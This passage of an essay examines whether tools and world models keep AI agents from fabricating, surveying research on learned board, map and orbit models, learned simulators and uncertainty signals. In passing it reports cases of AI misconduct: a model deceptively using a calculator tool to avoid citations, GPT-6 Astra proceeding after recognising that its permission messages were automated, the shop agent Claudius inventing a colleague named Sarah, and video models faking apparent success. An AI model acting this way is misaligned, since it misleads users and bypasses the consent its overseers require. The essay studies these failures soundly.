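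GPT-5, reasoning at high effort, got 39 per cent of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so it was wrong on about 49 per cent of all questions and abstained or gave a partial answer on about 12 per cent. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16 per cent right but had a hallucination rate of 26 per cent, so it was wrong on about 22 per cent and abstained or gave a partial answer on about 62 per cent.

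Suppose that each model had a perfect search tool but used it only for the questions on which it had abstained or answered partly. GPT-5 would then answer about 51 per cent of the questions correctly and Haiku about 78 per cent. Haiku would do better, despite answering fewer questions correctly without search, because it would search more often. This is only an illustration, since models may behave differently when they have a tool. But Jackson and colleagues also expect models like Haiku to suit work with tools, and note that poorly calibrated models may not use a tool when they need it.

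Half-familiar subjects are particularly risky. In a smaller experiment by Fan and colleagues, models abstained more often when asked about made-up artworks and research papers than about obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that a model has encountered traces of the real items, which makes a guess seem worthwhile. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal circuit misfires in much the same situation, when a name is familiar but the facts are not. An agent that searched only when it judged a subject to be unfamiliar would therefore look up completely unknown subjects but guess about those it knew slightly.

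A record of tool calls doesn't prove that the agent looked anything up, either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a deceptive habit that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

### Evidence that the agent ignores, and questions no tool covers

An agent may also call a tool, receive a clear result and ignore it. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, one comparison agent, which acted without writing thoughts, kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink after the text had shown that it wasn't there. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions in 81 per cent of cases. In 27 per cent it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and its reasoning sometimes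 showed that it had recognised them as automated.

Earlier mistakes in a conversation can also influence a model's answers despite new evidence. In HalluHard conversations, 3 to 20 per cent of the false references in the first answer reappeared in later answers. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models continuing from their own errors.

A tool can return only what somebody has made available to it. Drink prices are on the web, but Andon Labs' staff list may not be, so a web search that finds no Sarah at the company doesn't show that nobody by that name works there. A customer database could have helped if Andon Labs had entered its own contacts. But if Claudius kept the records, it might have entered Sarah as the restocking contact, and a later search would have returned the name Claudius had made up.

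## World models: whether predicting consequences keeps an agent from making things up

When no tool can return an answer, an agent may still be able to predict what its actions would do. The second main counterargument is that an agent with this ability has less need to guess, and less need for a body to find out.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely for anything that makes such predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term has covered models of how a system changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. The table separates three uses and shows what each could do for a shop agent whose delivery is late.

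| World model | In the shop | What it could add in an unfamiliar situation |
|---|---|---|
| Structure inside the language model | Internal activity that tracks which goods are in the building | The model would be less likely to write something that conflicts with the tracked facts |
| A separate simulator | A program that predicts the stock after each possible action | The agent could compare plans before acting on any of them |
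| A language model used as a simulator | A separate question to the model, such as "What happens if I restock now?" | The agent could get a prediction about anything that words can describe |

All three predict how a situation develops. They can't supply arbitrary facts, so Claudius couldn't have used any of them to find out whether Andon Labs employed a Sarah.

### Boards and street maps learned from sequences

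In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, now known as Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Its training data listed only the squares where players placed their pieces, not the resulting board positions. The researchers could still read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The result is the classic evidence that predicting a sequence can produce a model of whatever generated it.

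Such networks almost always predict legal moves, but that is a weak test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop disks into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A move is legal if the chosen column still has space. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking earlier moves, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

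Their stricter test checks whether a network allows the same continuations after different moves that lead to the same position, as it should if it tracks the board. They applied it to two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificial ones. Both had passed the usual tests, but the championship network allowed different continuations for most pairs of openings that led to the same board. When the researchers forced unexpected moves on both networks, the championship network broke down immediately, while the other continued to play almost perfectly.

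They also trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest after small changes to the street lengths, and some from random wandering. On ordinary trips, 96 to 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid. The table shows the percentage that remained valid when a random legal turn sometimes replaced the network's own choice.

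| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A driver with a map would find another way. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the wandering network's routes, and got streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the rate the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the result. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

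That conclusion was premature for the wandering network, in which Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map, as they report in *World Modeling in Transformers*. At 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the network's activity at least 90 per cent of the time. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at another intersection, the network usually chose the correct turn from there.

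The network made these errors because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the pattern for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happened mostly on trips unlike those in training. The trips used to draw the map had a median length of 32 moves, compared with 9 in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the true position after every move, the success rate in a severe detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent.

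A network can therefore apply correct knowledge to the wrong situation, much like the suggestion that Claudius followed the wrong analogue. But this defence applies only to the network trained on wandering routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections in the two networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. Those two seem to have learned habits from efficient routes rather than the street layout that the third network learned.

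### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Good predictions don't require knowledge of the underlying law. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had worked out that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them. This law also applies to problems about which the ellipses say nothing.

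Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it a little further on the forces acting on planets. A network that had already learned Newton's law should need few examples to predict other forces, but this one predicted them badly.

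A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues applied the same procedure to a method that had access to the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the path of a planet and ten numbers for part of it, and had to predict the numbers for the rest. The numbers were forces, but the models weren't told this. Most of their predictions were poor, although all three must have read Newton's law many times. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models might have done better if they had known the numbers were forces.

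The failure seems to depend on how researchers build the network. The original network sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and began training without information about which bins were adjacent. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) represented coordinates as plain numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own mistakes so that they didn't build up.

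What the network learned then depended on how many earlier positions it was given. Its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly when it was given 100, and the force almost perfectly when it was given only two. Two positions are enough in principle, because they show where a planet is and how it is moving.

The network with the longer view fitted ellipses and made the more accurate long-range predictions, so a developer selecting for accuracy would have chosen it. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that has learned the force could handle a situation unlike any in its training, but they didn't test this. If they are right, training for accurate prediction in familiar cases can favour a world model that fails in unfamiliar ones.

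### What a competent agent must have learned

These studies looked for world models in particular networks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, regardless of its training.

The proof uses only the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a jammed door, and an observer wants to know how often a push opens it. The observer gives the robot goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. A competent robot will usually start on the way that is more likely to succeed, so its first move carries information about the door. By varying the two options, the observer can narrow down the probability that a push works. The error in this estimate is at most

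√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability, n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent would.

Suppose a push works 90 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1. The error is at most about 14 percentage points for an agent that can handle goals with 11 steps, and about 3 for one that can handle 201. Agents that do well at longer tasks must therefore have learned more accurate models.

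The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the error for the agent with 201 steps can be more than three times that probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the conditions of the theorem. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn such rare transitions. But an unfamiliar situation is likely to involve them, so the guarantee is weakest where, according to the five-step argument, fabrication should be expected.

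It also assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where the agent can see everything and get from any state to any other. Claudius doesn't fit this description, because it couldn't see its own shelves. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, act partly at random or are less capable, though randomness makes the recovered model less accurate.

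Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots to use the world as its own model. The theorem still allows for simple robots without world models, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned one. The theorem also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, so an agent might have learned what deliveries do and still not use that knowledge when it writes an email.

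### Planning in a separate simulator

Yann LeCun, who argued that models which write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long outputs, proposed a different design in 2022. His agent would plan with a separate world model:

1. The agent turns what it senses into a compact description of the current state.
2. The world model predicts where each of several possible series of actions would lead.
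3. A cost function measures how far each predicted outcome is from the goal.
4. The agent takes the first action of the best series, senses the result and plans again.

In symbols, the second step repeats

ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, aₜ)

where ŝₜ is the predicted state at step t, aₜ is an action and f is the world model. The design could reduce one kind of fabrication, because the agent would choose an action for its predicted result and not because people often write about doing it. An agent that simulated a visit to 742 Evergreen Terrace would first have to find a way for software to travel.

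LeCun wants such models to learn largely from video. *A Survey* (2025), which covers simulators and world models for robots, reports his view that people build internal models through sight, particularly by seeing with two eyes. He also wants the model to predict a compact description of a scene, because many details, such as how every leaf on a tree moves, can't be predicted and don't matter to the plan.

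Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 when LeCun was the company's chief AI scientist, follows this approach. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how robot arms should pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings. This is evidence that a learned simulator can help a robot in a new room, though the type of task was familiar.

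Google DeepMind's Genie models generate scenes that a user can explore. According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), the first Genie learned a set of controls from videos that had no labels for the actions in them. The controls had consistent effects, even though they didn't correspond directly to physical actions. Genie 3, which the company announced in August 2025, generates scenes in real time that stay consistent for a few minutes. An agent could practise in such scenes without damaging real objects.

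Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind gives simulated experience a larger role in his position paper "LLMs can't jump", which The Decoder summarises in *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*. The paper's title refers to Albert Einstein's description of discovery, in which a scientist leaps from experience to new basic assumptions and then works out their consequences by logic. Zahavy accepts that language models can find patterns, follow logic and pick the most likely of several known explanations, but he denies that they can invent a cause that no one has yet described in language.

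Zahavy's example is general relativity. AI models usually learn by reducing their prediction errors, but Newton's physics left almost none to reduce. The known exception was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. Zahavy argues that an AI system would have added a planet too. Einstein instead imagined how it would feel to fall freely, and Zahavy takes this as a sign that his discovery depended on bodily experience. He thinks a world model that lets an agent act, for instance by cutting the cable of a simulated lift, could substitute for that experience.

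Bodily experience isn't enough for the leap, since the astronomers who proposed Vulcan, and those who reported seeing it, all had bodies and had felt themselves fall. A simulator may also mislead the agent. If it learned from ordinary video, its prediction of what happens after an agent cuts the cable will depend on what it learned from that video, and the orbit studies show that this may be a curve that fits the data instead of a law. The agent's experiments would then reproduce the simulator's mistakes.

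Zahavy writes about discovery, but his example also applies to fabrication. The proposed planet Vulcan and general relativity both went beyond what anyone had observed. Astronomers eventually accepted Einstein's theory and abandoned Vulcan because later observations supported the theory and never confirmed the planet. An agent that could make the leap Zahavy describes but couldn't test the result would be unable to tell whether it had discovered something or made it up.

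### Language models as simulators

A language model can also serve as the world model. An agent considering a plan can prompt it to describe the result, and the description may include effects that no physics program covers, such as a supplier getting annoyed. But the description comes from the same kind of text prediction that the agent was supposed to check.

Liu and Zhao (2024), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Embodied Environment with Imperfect World Models*, tried to improve a language model's knowledge of consequences by training it on simulated experience. Their method, GLIMO, used a simulator simpler than the environment in which the model would have to act. A language-model agent explored the simulator, checked whether its plans succeeded, and turned its experiences into questions and answers. Some questions were about reasons, some about what would have happened if the agent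 had acted differently, and some about what it remembered, such as "Where is the altar you encountered most recently?" Liu and Zhao then trained a text-only model on these questions and answers.

Liu and Zhao tested the method in a puzzle game and a driving simulator, training the models in a simplified version of each. Open models such as Llama 3 scored 1.5 to 2 times as high after the training. These models also beat GPT-4, which hadn't had the training, by 51.7 per cent in the game and 84.5 per cent in the driving tests. Training in an imperfect simulator can therefore give a language model skills that carry over to a different setting. However, the settings differed only moderately, and the tests also took place in simulators. Liu and Zhao didn't count fabrications, so an agent that drove better might still have made up things it claimed to see.

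A model that acts as a simulator also has to keep its account of the situation consistent. Vafa and colleagues tested this in a 2024 study with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the seating. When the clues don't settle it, two different sets of clues can leave the same arrangements possible, and a consistent solver will then accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and none of the eight models scored above 0.53.

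These models are now old, and newer ones that reason before answering may be more consistent. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a text simulator by its final answers. A shop agent might correctly predict that a late delivery will leave the machine empty, but predict something else if it reads the supplier's two emails in the opposite order.

### Simulators that make things up

Learned simulators can fabricate too. *PISA Experiments* (2025) tested video models on scenes in which an object falls. The models often got the object's path wrong and sometimes added objects that weren't in the scene. An agent that planned with such a video could rely on something that existed only in the video, much as HEAL's language models planned to use a washing machine that wasn't in the room.

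In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied what video models do outside their training range. They built a two-dimensional simulator in which plain shapes moved and collided according to known laws, such as the law of inertia, and trained models on the resulting videos. The models made perfect predictions for scenes like those in training. Their predictions for new combinations of familiar elements improved with the scale of training. They failed on scenes outside the training range, and greater scale didn't solve the problem.

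In those scenes, the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Kang and colleagues also found that colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. Suppose every red object in training was a ball and every blue one a square. A model that matches by colour would tend to turn a blue ball into a square. The blue squares would be close analogues by the model's measure, but colour has no effect on how things move.

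A later paper, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), reports that a video model learned a law of motion for a swinging object, and that its predictions followed that law in new cases, although its training never scored it on physics. But the model couldn't produce the swing from a single frame. The paper therefore separates three abilities that an overall score combines: following a law, inferring the current state from an image, and predicting how that state changes over time.

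Carrying the state forward is also difficult when one physical law takes over from another, as when a falling object hits something and passes on its motion. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models did worse on such scenes than on scenes with a single law, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) says that even the best models still often break physical laws.

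Planning may make these errors worse. *VGI-Bench* (2026) gave video models goals to reach and rules to follow, and found that these demands could lead the models to violate physical cause and effect in order to show apparent success. In one video, a laptop tilts up but the cup on its lid doesn't roll off. A simulator that tends to show the requested result is a poor test of whether a plan will work.

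### Knowing that a prediction is out of range

Even an unbiased simulator can mislead a planner, because the planner looks for the best prediction. Suppose an agent has one familiar plan that the simulator correctly gives a 70 per cent chance of success. It also has ten strange plans that will all fail. The simulator has learned nothing about these, so it gives each of them a random figure between 0 and 100 per cent. The probability that at least one gets more than 70 per cent is

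1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

so the agent will almost certainly choose a plan that fails. An agent without a simulator might have stuck to what it knew.

A signal that a prediction is out of range would prevent this. One common approach is to train several simulators separately and mark a plan down when they disagree about it:

score = average prediction − λ × disagreement

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. In the example, the simulators would probably give each strange plan very different figures, and the familiar plan would win. But this works only if they make different mistakes. If all of them imitate the same closest training example, as Kang and colleagues' video models did, they may agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement can therefore reveal a missing analogue but may not reveal a wrong one.

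Networks seem to contain other usable signals. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that researchers could tell from a video model's internal activity whether a scene was physically plausible, even when the model's own videos broke the same physical laws. In the Manhattan network, the pattern for the taxi's position grew weak before many wrong turns. A monitor could in principle detect this and stop the taxi, but Beckmann and colleagues used the pattern to explain and correct errors, not to make the network abstain. Similarly, language models often contain information about which questions they can't answer, but answer them anyway. Researchers have begun to build such signals into the models themselves, and *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) lists work on video generation with calibrated uncertainty.

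The agent can also test its predictions by acting. Zeng and colleagues' agents wrote programs for the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games and used them as world models. When a prediction was wrong, the agent learned that its rules needed changing. This works where mistakes do little harm and the result appears at once. It's less useful for an email to a customer about a payment account, because the money may be gone before the agent learns that its prediction was wrong.

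Without an advance warning or a test of this kind, a world model helps only as far as its rules happen to hold in the new situation. Claudius started from a false state, which a better model of how suppliers behave would not have corrected. A world model can also make a fabrication more elaborate. Starting from "Sarah has agreed to restock," a simulator could reasonably predict that the goods would come on Thursday, adding a delivery date to the agent's false belief about an imaginary colleague.

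Claudius could have caught the fabrication by using the same simulator to predict what else would be true if it had talked with Sarah. The conversation would have left messages in Slack or email, so Claudius could have searched for them, found none and withdrawn the claim.
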